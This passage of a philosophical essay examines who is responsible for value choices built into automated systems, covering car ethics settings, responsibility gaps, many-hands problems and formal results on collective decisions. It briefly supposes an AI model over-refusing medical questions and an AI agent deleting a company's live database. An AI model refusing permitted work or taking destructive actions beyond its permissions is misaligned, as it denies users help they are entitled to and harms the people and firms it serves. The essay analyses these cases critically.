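At x = 0.6, the passenger counts one and a half times as much as the pedestrian. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the weighted risk is 0.30 for the passenger and 0.36 for the pedestrian, so the car swerves. If q is 0.7, the pedestrian's weighted risk drops to 0.28 and the car goes straight, although an impartial car would still swerve. At x = 0.95, the car would kill the pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that such a setting would be legal. They want regulators or courts to limit how much a setting can favor the passenger, and they would hold the manufacturer liable as well if the dial allowed an illegal setting.

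The dial also leaves the choice in some crashes to the manufacturer. When the passenger is safe either way and the car must hit several pedestrians or one passer-by, the setting makes no difference, and the car follows a built-in rule to minimise deaths. The dial also doesn't help when the car is empty, as Waymo's cars are for nearly half of their miles in California.

The moral case for the knob is that people should make such decisions for themselves. Contissa and colleagues cite Jason Millar, who argues that owners, rather than designers, should keep responsibility for the moral choices a technology carries out for them. Germany's Ethics Commission raised a related concern, warning that a state that prescribed the correct ethical course would be acting "in a very paternalistic manner" (quoted in Bracanović, *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*).

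This argument is persuasive when the person who chooses also bears the risk. Kauppinen would let a passenger pick the altruistic setting, which gives up some of her own safety. But a passenger who picks the egoistic setting is also deciding about the life of a stranger, who has no say in the choice. Kauppinen would forbid that setting, since accepting a minute chance of dying in a rare accident is not too much to ask of a user. Such a ban may be open to other objections, but it is not paternalistic, because it overrides the user's choice to protect other people rather than the user herself.

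In *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, Soltanzadeh and colleagues (2020) add that adjustable settings would narrow the responsibility gap by making it clearer who is responsible. They compare the settings to bicycle helmets. Once helmets existed, manufacturers became responsible for making them safe and riders for wearing them. Similarly, carmakers would become responsible for fitting ethics settings and users for the settings they select.

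Choosing a car's setting makes the user responsible only if she understood the setting and it affected the outcome. Otherwise, blaming her would turn the dial into a moral crumple zone, because she would take the blame for options the manufacturer wrote.

### When everyone picks the selfish setting

Many people would probably choose to protect themselves. In surveys that Contissa and colleagues cite, people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that put passengers first. Bracanović mentions a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers give some support to the main objection to the knob, made by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller.

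As Bracanović explains it, they argue that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off if all do so. *Autonomous cars*, Pan's (2022) slides on their article, gives their example of three people in two cars. One person dies if the cars minimise harm, but the expected number of deaths is 1.5 if each car protects its own passengers.

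Extending the example shows why people would still choose the selfish setting. Suppose one car carries one person and the other carries two, each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats, and chance determines which car can act. The table gives your chance of dying in such a crash.

| | Everyone else is impartial | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| You are impartial | 1/3 | 2/3 |
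| You are selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If everyone is impartial, the lone traveller always dies, so your chance of dying is 1/3. If only you are selfish, you die only when you are alone and the other car acts, so your chance is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If only you are impartial, you die whenever you are alone, and also when you are one of the pair and the selfish lone traveller's car acts, so your chance is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. If everyone is selfish, the people in whichever car acts survive, so your chance of dying is 1/2.

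You are safer with the selfish setting whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, everyone faces a risk of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose a single setting that minimises harm to everyone affected.

The result depends on nobody knowing which seat she will have. Someone who always drives alone would die in every such crash under the mandatory setting but in only half of them if everyone were selfish, so she has a self-interested reason to oppose the rule. When both cars carry one person, exactly one dies under either setting, so the rule saves nobody. The case for a mandatory setting therefore depends partly on what is fair between people who travel alone and people who travel together.

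Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting. He argues that each uses some people merely as a means of saving others, and he prefers cars with no programmed rule for choosing between lives. But as Hübner and White observed, a car without such a rule will still do something.

Gogoll and Müller's argument also limits what users can be responsible for. Each user can be responsible for choosing the selfish setting, but no user could have reduced the risk to 1/3 on her own. A legislature could, and perhaps manufacturers acting together could too. If they let users choose the setting, knowing the likely result, they are responsible for that decision.

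### Driving styles and defaults

Tesla already lets drivers make a milder choice of this sort. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers and brakes but requires the driver's attention. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that Tesla had tested a mode with that name in 2018 and removed it after a public outcry. A driver who selects such a profile trades other people's safety against her own time on an ordinary journey.

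The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for information after reports on social media that cars in its "Mad Max" mode could exceed speed limits. NHTSA also said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" (Shepardson, 2025). Earlier that month it had opened an investigation into the whole driver-assistance system, which was in 2.9 million Teslas. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) counts 58 reported problems, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

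The regulator's decision to question Tesla suggests that the company can be responsible even when the driver is fully responsible. The driver has a legal duty to supervise the car, and someone who picks a profile called Mad Max can hardly claim to have expected gentle driving. But Tesla decided what the profile does and offered it to drivers. If the profile lets the car break the speed limit, the reasoning of Contissa and colleagues about illegal settings would make Tesla liable as well.

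Responsibility is harder to assign when a user never opens the settings menu. Suppose a car comes set to pass cyclists at one metre and its owner can choose a wider gap. Kauppinen holds people responsible for a risky situation only if they were in a position to know of the risk, could reasonably have avoided it and acted voluntarily. An owner who reads about the choice and keeps one metre to save time meets all three conditions, and she has chosen the gap just as much as if she had entered it herself. An owner who could not have known about the option chose to use the car but did not choose the gap. An owner who knew there were safety settings but never looked at them falls in between. How much she is responsible for depends on how easy the settings were to find and whether she had reason to think they mattered.

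The manufacturer's position is the same in all these cases. It knew what the default was and could expect many owners to keep it, so it made the value choice for them by setting the default. It could instead have designed the car not to move until the owner had picked a distance. But an owner who doesn't know how much another 20 centimetres would reduce the danger to a cyclist would still be guessing.

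## The view that no one is left responsible

An owner who guesses at a passing distance still chooses one, but when a car learns its driving policy, nobody has to choose the distance. The car may then act in ways that neither its owner nor its maker expected. Some philosophers conclude that when this causes harm, nobody deserves blame for it. They call this a "responsibility gap", a term that comes from Andreas Matthias.

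### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and the specification gives the operator control over it. The same reasoning applies even to a candle. If someone burns down his house while using one normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Sometimes neither is at fault. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, society treats the loss as an accident and bears the cost.

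A machine that keeps learning after it is sold does not fit this scheme. Matthias describes an office tower lift that adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error, so occasional mistakes are part of how it improves. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run, but cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular morning. The building's manager did not make the lift behave this way.

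1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning system lack that control and foresight for some of the things it does.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So when one of those things harms someone, nobody deserves blame.

Matthias mostly defends the second step. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, also defends the third. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people. They also built it to learn, so it can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer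 accepted a risk, much as an artillery officer accepts that shells may land off target. But the more autonomously the weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.

The last candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that people can blame something only if they can imagine punishing it, and that only a being that can suffer can be punished. Its suffering would have to matter enough that people would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. Autonomous weapons would therefore resemble child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to deserve punishment.

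Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must adapt its moral practice and laws. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so armies should not use such weapons.

The comparison with child soldiers also counts against Sparrow. A commander who gives rifles to ten-year-olds and sends them into a village may not control which house they attack, but he is to blame for sending them, and most people would blame him for the deaths too. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. Sparrow's and Matthias's arguments concern particular outputs, so they leave room for blame over earlier decisions, which often include value choices. Philosophers who deny that gaps exist take this point much further.

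### What the system learned to pursue

Matthias says that his lift tries to minimise overall waiting time. Suppose that a hundred people use it in an hour. If everyone waits one minute, they wait 100 minutes in total. If 99 of them wait half a minute and one waits half an hour, the total is

99 × 0.5 + 30 = 79.5 minutes.

A lift that minimises the total wait will produce the second pattern. The executive's delay may have been an accident that happened while the lift was learning, but it may also have been a result of giving everyone else quicker service. Someone at the manufacturer decided to minimise the total wait and not, say, the longest wait. That was a value choice, and the person could make it without knowing who would be stuck on the 34th floor.

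The value choice is even clearer in another of his examples, a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms, which cause patients distress and expense. Matthias argues that nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm, because the programmer "(correctly) decided" to push errors towards the less dangerous kind. But if the programmer chose well, then she made a choice.

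A threshold makes the choice explicit. Let p be the system's estimate of the probability that a patient has cancer, M the badness of missing a cancer and A the badness of a false alarm. Raising the alarm is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + M).

If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise the alarm when a patient's estimated chance of cancer is above 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Suppose 1,000 patients fall between these two thresholds and 20 of them have cancer. With the lower threshold, the system finds those 20 cancers and gives 980 healthy people a false alarm, which is 49 false alarms for each cancer found. Whoever sets the threshold has judged whether that is worth it, and she can make that judgment without being able to predict which patients will get the false alarms.

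Matthias rejects this kind of reply in another footnote. He writes that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This is a reasonable answer about one passenger's delay, because the manufacturer has only statistical knowledge. It knows that some people will almost certainly suffer, without knowing who. But choosing between two policies means choosing between two patterns of harm, and that choice calls for statistical knowledge.

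Sometimes the trade-off appears only during training. Matthias imagines a robot dog that changes how it walks to improve its performance, learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. Nobody decided that battery life mattered more than the child's safety, but a designer who rewards a robot for saving power without penalizing collisions has left that safety out of the robot's objective. She is answerable for the omission, and whether she deserves blame depends on whether a careful designer would have foreseen that the robot might gallop. The same question is easier to answer for a car that learns from recordings of human drivers to pass cyclists closely, because anyone can measure the distances in the recordings before using them.

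### Values that nobody wrote down

The robot dog's designer left something out by oversight, but Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Mind the Gaps* that designers of autonomous systems cannot avoid leaving things out. The paper uses "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. For a self-driving car, the gap arises because city streets are too varied to describe completely, the system is hard to predict, and the car takes over judgements that people used to make without having to spell them out. The incomplete specification weakens both conditions for blame, since the car's behaviour may not reflect its makers' intentions and they may not foresee it.

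In one of their examples, a vision system might give an object an 83% chance of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks identical to a human, it might give the same object a 26% chance of being a person and a 67% chance of being a road sign. If the car hits the pedestrian as a result, the collision is an accident and doesn't show that anyone valued pedestrians too little. How cautious the car should be when it is unsure is a separate question, which calls for the same sort of threshold as the cancer test.

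Their medical case involves an unstated value choice. A system called AI Clinician advises doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It sorts each intensive-care patient into one of 750 states and recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors disagree about the right balance between the two, and the system tends to recommend more of the drugs and less fluid than patients had received. Its designers had to turn the aim of curing the patient into scores for the states. If those scores reward survival alone, for instance, a patient who recovers fully counts the same as one who survives with severe disabilities. A designer who sets the scores is therefore ranking patients' interests, perhaps without ever having thought of it that way.

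Burton and colleagues suggest a partial remedy based on reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. Engineers would use simulations to find borderline situations, such as a car that can avoid an obstacle only by breaking the speed limit. People with relevant expertise and no financial stake would then judge what the car should do, compare their judgements with their principles and with what is technically possible, and revise whichever seemed less secure. This would give the makers more control and understanding, and so more responsibility. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that it would not cover what happens to the system after design. They also note that negligent ignorance is no excuse, so a company that could have carried out such an exercise but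 did not would have a weak defence if it said it had never considered the question.

Writing the values down does not fully solve the problem either, as the AI model Claude illustrates. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a long constitution for it in January 2026 and uses it in training. Because Claude usually cannot tell who has sent a message, Anthropic wants it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send that message and ask which response would be best as a policy for the whole group. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, would use the answer to hurt others, but it can grant other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm.

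A simple formula, which is not Anthropic's own, captures the reasoning. If a fraction f of the senders would each do harm H with the answer, and the others would each gain a benefit B, then answering is better when

(1 − f) × B > f × H.

If f is one in a thousand, refusing is better only if the harm is more than 999 times the benefit. A refusal then disappoints 999 people with innocent purposes to protect a possible victim. Anthropic has stated this value choice openly.

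But nobody enters B and H into the finished model. Training determines where refusals begin, and Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not fit the description in every respect. Suppose Claude refused far more medical questions than the constitution can justify. If Anthropic could not reasonably have discovered this, the excess refusals would be an accident of training. If it had found the pattern in testing and released the model anyway, it would have accepted the trade-off. In either case, a patient who got no answer could ask Anthropic for its reasons and compare them with what it had published.

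### Many hands

Even when people at a firm clearly made a value choice, it may be hard to find one person who made it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) applies it to software, where teams make most decisions and each team builds on the work of others. Suppose one team at a carmaker chooses the training data, another rewards the software for short journeys, a third writes the safety tests, and a manager sets the release date. The car ends up passing cyclists at a distance of 80 centimetres, though nobody at the company chose that distance.

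Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, see the same difficulty in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent's behaviour comes from a combination of its data, objectives, design and live inputs, and no single person controls them all. Yet Medsker and Virmani object to explaining a failure by calling the agent autonomous. If an agent deletes a company's live database, people had still defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Spreading control among many people therefore makes responsibility harder to trace, but it does not follow that no one is responsible.

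Learned behaviour and incomplete specification mostly threaten responsibility for accidents. Many hands can threaten responsibility for the value choice itself, because the choice may emerge from a series of smaller decisions that each looked harmless. Several recent papers work out mathematically when this can happen.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, define responsibility narrowly, so that a person is responsible for an outcome if she could at some point have prevented it on her own. They apply this definition to the procedure for launching American nuclear missiles, in which the president must give the order and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because any of them could have stopped the launch. If the president gives the order but the missiles don't launch, no one is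 responsible by this definition, because neither officer could have made the launch happen alone.

A carmaker's procedures can create the same situation. If the safety team and the product team must both approve any wider gap for cyclists, and both refuse, each can say that the other would have blocked the change anyway. Nobody is then responsible, in this narrow sense, for keeping the gap at 80 centimetres. But if both teams approve a harmful new setting, each is responsible, because each could have vetoed it. So when a company requires many approvals, it may be harder to say who is responsible for keeping a setting than for changing it.

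For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone can see the earlier moves, Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure has no responsibility gap exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the process unfolds, at some point one person could impose either answer. Their example is a dean who can decide a matter or hand it to a committee of three. No committee member can settle the vote alone, but the dean could have decided either way and remains responsible whatever the committee does. The same applies to a chief executive who leaves the passing distance to a committee. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that a procedure must also be an elected dictatorship if it never spreads responsibility for an outcome over several people.

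When nobody is responsible for an outcome, somebody may still be responsible for that gap in responsibility. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) give the example of a conference where nobody reviews a submitted paper because the chair never assigned it. They prove that if people act one after another, each acting once, and the result breaks a rule, someone is always responsible at some level, though perhaps only for the fact that nobody was responsible for a gap. For the carmaker, this suggests asking who set up a process in which no one had to approve the passing distance.

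These proofs use a stricter definition of responsibility than most people do. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, two factories each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish in a river. If both dump their stock at the same time, neither is responsible by the definition, because neither could have saved the fish alone. Most people would blame both. Some of the gaps in these models would therefore disappear under a more ordinary definition.

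### The price of a single answer

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) use a weaker test. Someone is responsible for a feature of an outcome if she contributed to it and could have acted in a way that made her contribution less likely. By this test, both factories are responsible for the dead fish. Braham and van Hees then look for two defects in group decisions, voids and fragmentation. A void is a feature of the outcome for which nobody is responsible. Fragmentation occurs when different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome.

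They illustrate fragmentation with an economics department choosing among three candidates. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chair decides in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, since voting for Charlie would have made that less likely. She isn't responsible for the hiring of a man, because she voted for the only woman. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the hiring of a man, but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

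Their theorem concerns procedures with at least three possible outcomes. If such a procedure can neither leave a void nor fragment responsibility, one person is a dictator, meaning that she can bring about any outcome, whatever the others do. Without a dictator, at least one combination of choices will leave a void or fragment responsibility, although that combination may be rare in practice.

This matters when automation replaces many deciders with one. When thousands of drivers each choose how much room to leave cyclists, every driver is responsible for her own passes, but perhaps nobody is responsible for the overall pattern of risk. A single person who could set the distance for every car would be responsible for both the setting and the pattern. Automation could therefore close a responsibility gap that existed among human drivers, the reverse of what Matthias feared. The theorem does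 not show that the change would be good, though, and Braham and van Hees reject dictatorship because it concentrates power and loses other participants' knowledge.

A carmaker is also made up of many people, so the theorem applies again inside the company unless a single executive can impose any passing distance she likes. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids, and they point to disasters such as the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal to show what is wrong with rules that would let culpable managers escape responsibility. Their preference seems right for value choices. If the safety team is responsible for the risk to cyclists and the product team for the length of journeys, a cyclist can get a partial answer from each, whereas a void would leave nobody to ask.

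### Taking responsibility voluntarily

If automating a decision does leave no one responsible for it, someone could agree to take responsibility. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reports Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a "person of sufficiently high standing" could accept responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. The paper compares this to some carmakers' pledges to bear responsibility for any accidents their self-driving cars cause. Champagne and Tonkens are replying to Sparrow, who thought it unfair to blame an officer for decisions she did not control. An officer who agreed in advance to accept responsibility has less reason to object to being blamed.

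But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone deserve it, just as a sister who offers to be punished for her brother's theft does not become a thief. An officer who volunteers could also become one of Elish's moral crumple zones, and her consent would make it easier for others to escape blame. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), therefore rejects the idea that people should take on liability to blame and punishment. He argues that they can instead make themselves answerable for harm, even after it has occurred, by declaring that they are, much as people give permission by saying so.

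Kiener's version fits accidents well, because a carmaker that could not have foreseen a strange failure can still undertake to explain it to the victim. The declaration adds less for value choices, because the people who set the threshold or the reward already owe their reasons to those affected. It would help most where many people contributed to the choice. If an executive accepts responsibility for how much room a car leaves when passing a cyclist, the cyclist has someone to ask about it. An automatic explanation is no substitute. Lima and colleagues warn that systems that explain their own decisions can seem to be appropriate targets of blame, which hides their developers' responsibility.

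Goetze thinks developers should take responsibility whether or not they volunteer. He rejects several other remedies. Strict liability, in his view, replaces a moral question with a legal one, and professional codes do not explain why the burden should fall on developers in particular. His own account starts from family life. When a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, people expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even though they did not do it. A parent who only scolded the child, as a stranger might, would seem to have misunderstood what it is to be a parent.

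Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement. It exists when people cannot tell exactly where their agency ends and another's begins. He relates it to the regret of a driver who kills someone through no fault of his own. Developers are entangled with a system because they choose its training data, design its rewards and decide when its training is complete. When the system harms someone, they should apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where they can and keep it from happening again, even if none of them is to blame.

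This accounts for duties that the gap argument would otherwise leave unexplained. But Goetze says the duty is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity, which has the strange consequence that a devoted engineer would owe the victims more than a contractor who thought of the work as just a job, even if they had written the same code. Goetze also concedes too much about value choices. His list of what developers decide gives good grounds for holding them responsible in the ordinary way for the data and the rewards. The boundary of their agency becomes unclear only when the system does something those decisions did not settle.

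Matthias now seems less concerned with individual programmers than with who holds power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Whether a gap can be welcome

All these remedies assume that a gap is bad. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it is sometimes good. Moral considerations often conflict so that every option wrongs someone or sacrifices something important, as when an ambulance dispatcher has two urgent calls and one free vehicle. Whoever chooses has to live with that. Danaher describes three ways of coping. The dispatcher can persuade herself that the choice was not really tragic, make it and bear the psychological consequences, or pass it to someone else.

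Passing a decision to a colleague only moves the burden, because the colleague will then lose sleep over it. Danaher thinks that delegating to a machine reduces the burden, since a machine does not suffer over its choices. This benefit depends on accepting a responsibility gap, because the burden would return if people insisted on blaming someone for every choice the machine made.

Automating tragic choices could be a considerable relief to people who make them every week. But a dispatching system needs a policy, and someone has to decide whether it sends the ambulance to the younger caller, the nearer one or the one more likely to survive. The people who set that policy make the tragic choice in a meeting, without hearing the callers' voices. That probably makes the choice easier to bear, and perhaps easier to make well, but they are still responsible for it.

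The dispatcher needs freedom from guilt and recrimination over particular callers. She can have that while the people who wrote the policy remain answerable for it, so her relief does not require a gap in responsibility for the value choice. Danaher makes a stronger case for a gap in blame than for a gap in answerability. When people would have died under every available policy, blaming those who chose a defensible one achieves little, and they may not deserve it. But the family of the caller who got no ambulance can still ask why. Sparrow says that even the relatives of enemy soldiers are entitled to know who was responsible for the deaths and for what reasons.

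## The view that automation moves nothing

On the view that automation moves nothing, a programmed policy is like any earlier policy decision, and the people who make it are responsible for it in the usual way. Long before ambulance dispatching was automated, for example, somebody decided how many ambulances a district would pay for. With fewer ambulances more callers waited, and the family of a caller who got none could ask why. Supporters can argue that earlier policies had already settled who bore which risk, that a driver's reflexes were never choices, and that the alleged responsibility gaps are ordinary cases of risk-taking or accident.

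### Choices made before any machine

Suppose a child steps into the road 13.5 metres in front of a car. The driver takes one second to react, then brakes, slowing the car by 7 metres per second every second. At 30 km/h she travels 8.3 metres before she brakes and 5 metres afterwards, so she stops about 20 centimetres short of the child. At 50 km/h she travels 13.9 metres in the first second, so she hits the child at full speed. Whoever chooses between these two speed limits for a street is trading children's safety against everyone's travelling time, and knows the risk only statistically, since nobody knows which child will be hit.

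Road builders make value choices too. When a driver passes a cyclist, the clearance she can leave depends on the road's spare width, which the council determined when it built the road. Suppose the legislature then requires a clearance of at least one metre, and no sensible driver will go within half a metre of an oncoming car. If the spare width is 1.8 metres, the driver can choose any clearance from 1 to 1.3 metres. If it is 1.4 metres, she has to wait until the other car has gone. In medicine, a committee that recommends a drug for patients above a certain level of risk has likewise decided how many people should put up with side effects to prevent one heart attack.

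Simpson and Müller (2015) describe in *Just War and Robots' Killings* how responsibility for such choices is normally divided. Every engineered system has what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it ought to have. To set it, people must weigh the cost of building the system against its value and the expected losses from failure, and consider who would bear those losses. If a bridge with a posted limit of 5 tons collapses because someone drove a 7-ton truck over it, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector as well. If the engineer met the legal standard and had no reason to know that it was too lax, responsibility is plausibly public. A driverless car would fit this scheme without any new theory.

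This view is weakest where earlier policies settled little. A red light requires a driver to stop, but a law that only requires drivers to leave a cyclist "a safe distance" leaves nearly everything to their judgment. The legislators have decided that the cyclist's safety matters, but not how it compares with the passenger's time or the danger from oncoming traffic, so each driver has to choose the distance herself. Officials who apply a loosely worded rule case by case are in a similar position. When designers program the distance into an automated car, they remove this discretion from drivers and make a choice that the legislators never made, though the legislators are still responsible for leaving it open.

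Drivers measured in Melbourne left cyclists very different amounts of room, so law and road layout clearly had not determined the gap. Even an exact minimum distance doesn't fully determine the gap when people have to follow it, because some break the rule, as some drivers in the Australian Capital Territory did. A fleet of automated cars that kept to the minimum would carry out the legislators' choice more faithfully than human drivers do.

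### Reflexes and habits

Lin argued that a driver who reacts in a split second has an excuse that a programmer lacks. The same premise can support the opposite conclusion, that automation moves no responsibility. A driver who swerves in panic has not weighed the family in the oncoming car against the deer in front of her. She has made no value choice, so she has no responsibility for one to pass on. The programmer who later decides how a car should respond to deer is responsible for that decision, but that responsibility did not come from the driver.

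This seems right about real emergencies, which a driver may meet once in her life. Passing a cyclist is different because regular drivers do it repeatedly, and the gap they leave becomes a habit. Hardly anyone deliberates about a habit while acting on it. A driver may still be responsible for it on either of two theories that Himmelreich (2019) discusses in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*.

On tracing theories, a person can be responsible for something outside her control if it results from something she did control. Suppose a cyclist once shouted at a driver for passing too close, and the driver didn't change how she drove. Her later close passes can be traced to that occasion, when she could have changed. On rational-relations theories, responsibility depends instead on whether what a person does reflects her judgements and attitudes. If a driver squeezes past cyclists for twenty years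 but leaves plenty of room around parked sports cars, her habit reveals a good deal about what she values, even if she never thought of it that way.

Neither theory makes every driver responsible for the exact gap they leave when passing a cyclist. Someone who learned from an instructor who passed closely, in a town where everybody did the same, may never have had occasion to question it. Drivers also get little feedback. A woman who thinks she leaves 1.2 metres may be leaving 90 centimetres because she misjudges the width of her car, and that mistake is not evidence of how much she cares about cyclists. Many drivers are probably responsible for how careful they are in general, and for continuing to pass closely after a warning, but much less responsible for the exact gap.

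The argument from reflexes therefore fails for a large part of ordinary driving, but its failure doesn't show that responsibility moves. If the driver with the twenty-year habit sells her car and takes driverless taxis, she makes no more close passes, but she is still responsible for the ones she made.

### Risk-takers and accidents

Sebastiano Panichella, who tests the safety of robots and drones, gives the everyday version of the third argument in the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026). He holds users responsible if they misuse an autonomous system, and the manufacturer responsible if the design was poor or something technical failed, which is how people treat any dangerous tool. But Matthias worried about learning systems that do harm when nobody has misused them or made a mistake, so the argument has to cover those cases too.

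Himmelreich's answer depends on an exact definition of control. A person controls an outcome if there is an order she can give that meets two conditions:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders an autonomous weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs one while out of contact. By this definition she does not control that bombing, because the weapon might have chosen another target or none given the same order. She does control whether a weapon that may bomb something is deployed. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and he thinks she can be responsible for taking the risk even though she isn't responsible for the particular bombing.

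To make this plausible, Himmelreich imagines a killer with two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The killer also has bad intentions, which most commanders do not, so Himmelreich adds a mountain rescue case. A commander sends rangers after an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. She may deserve no blame, but people can still ask her to justify the attempt.

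The definition needs some revision before it can deal with value choices. Himmelreich describes the probabilistic outcome as "some target is bombed or no target is bombed", which covers everything that could happen once the weapon is in the air. A commander who sends a well-tested weapon and one who sends a weapon known to mistake surrendering soldiers for fighters both control that outcome, but they differ in the size of the risk. The argument becomes much more useful if the outcome includes the probabilities, such as a one in a thousand chance of hitting the wrong people rather than one in ten, because the people who design and test a system can often change those probabilities.

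Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, reaches a similar result by dropping the requirement that Himmelreich keeps. In one of her cases, a robot helps care home residents stand up. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Arguably nobody was negligent in failing to foresee this. Porter accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge in such cases, but traces responsibility to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate, both the staff who use the robot and the people who designed and approved it. They deserve blame if they were negligent or if the robot's purpose did not justify the risk to people like Tom. This standard is strict because a careful manager could fail it by misjudging the robot's worth.

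Simpson and Müller are more willing to excuse people. They agree that handing a task to a nearly competent agent does not relieve anyone of responsibility, just as an adult who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home is negligent. But they think an engineered system can kill people without anyone being at fault, as when a bridge falls after rain expected once in 300 years and making it stronger would have wasted money needed elsewhere. They allow that the same could be true of an autonomous weapon that attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants, provided it put civilians at less risk than a human army would and was as safe as technology allowed.

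Simpson and Müller also point out that we may learn nothing from a single failure about whether a system is good enough. If no more than one patient in a thousand should hallucinate after taking the malaria drug Mefloquine, we can't tell from one man's hallucinations whether the drug meets that standard. We have to count the side effects across everyone who takes it. The company knows that its drug will harm some patients, so it is responsible and may owe them compensation, but it may still deserve no blame for selling a product that does more good than harm. Similarly, a single collision between a driverless car and a cyclist is often not enough to show that the programmed gap was too small.

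In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. When an autonomous machine causes harm, they argue, either nobody deserves blame or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is how to build machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more cautious and does not rule gaps out, but asks when they are supposed to occur. In his example, an engineer releases a highly autonomous vehicle that she cannot predict or control, without trying to identify or reduce the dangers, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, and would be even more so if she had known the risk was high or had wanted to hurt someone. So the system's autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice. A gap could arise only where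 people took due care, and Königs complains that nobody has said in which of those cases someone would be to blame if the machine were an ordinary one.

This challenge is hard for Matthias to meet. He could reply that releasing an unpredictable system itself makes the case different. But if a careful person would have released the system, given its purpose and how well people had tested it, the harm looks like an accident with any other machine, and otherwise somebody was careless.

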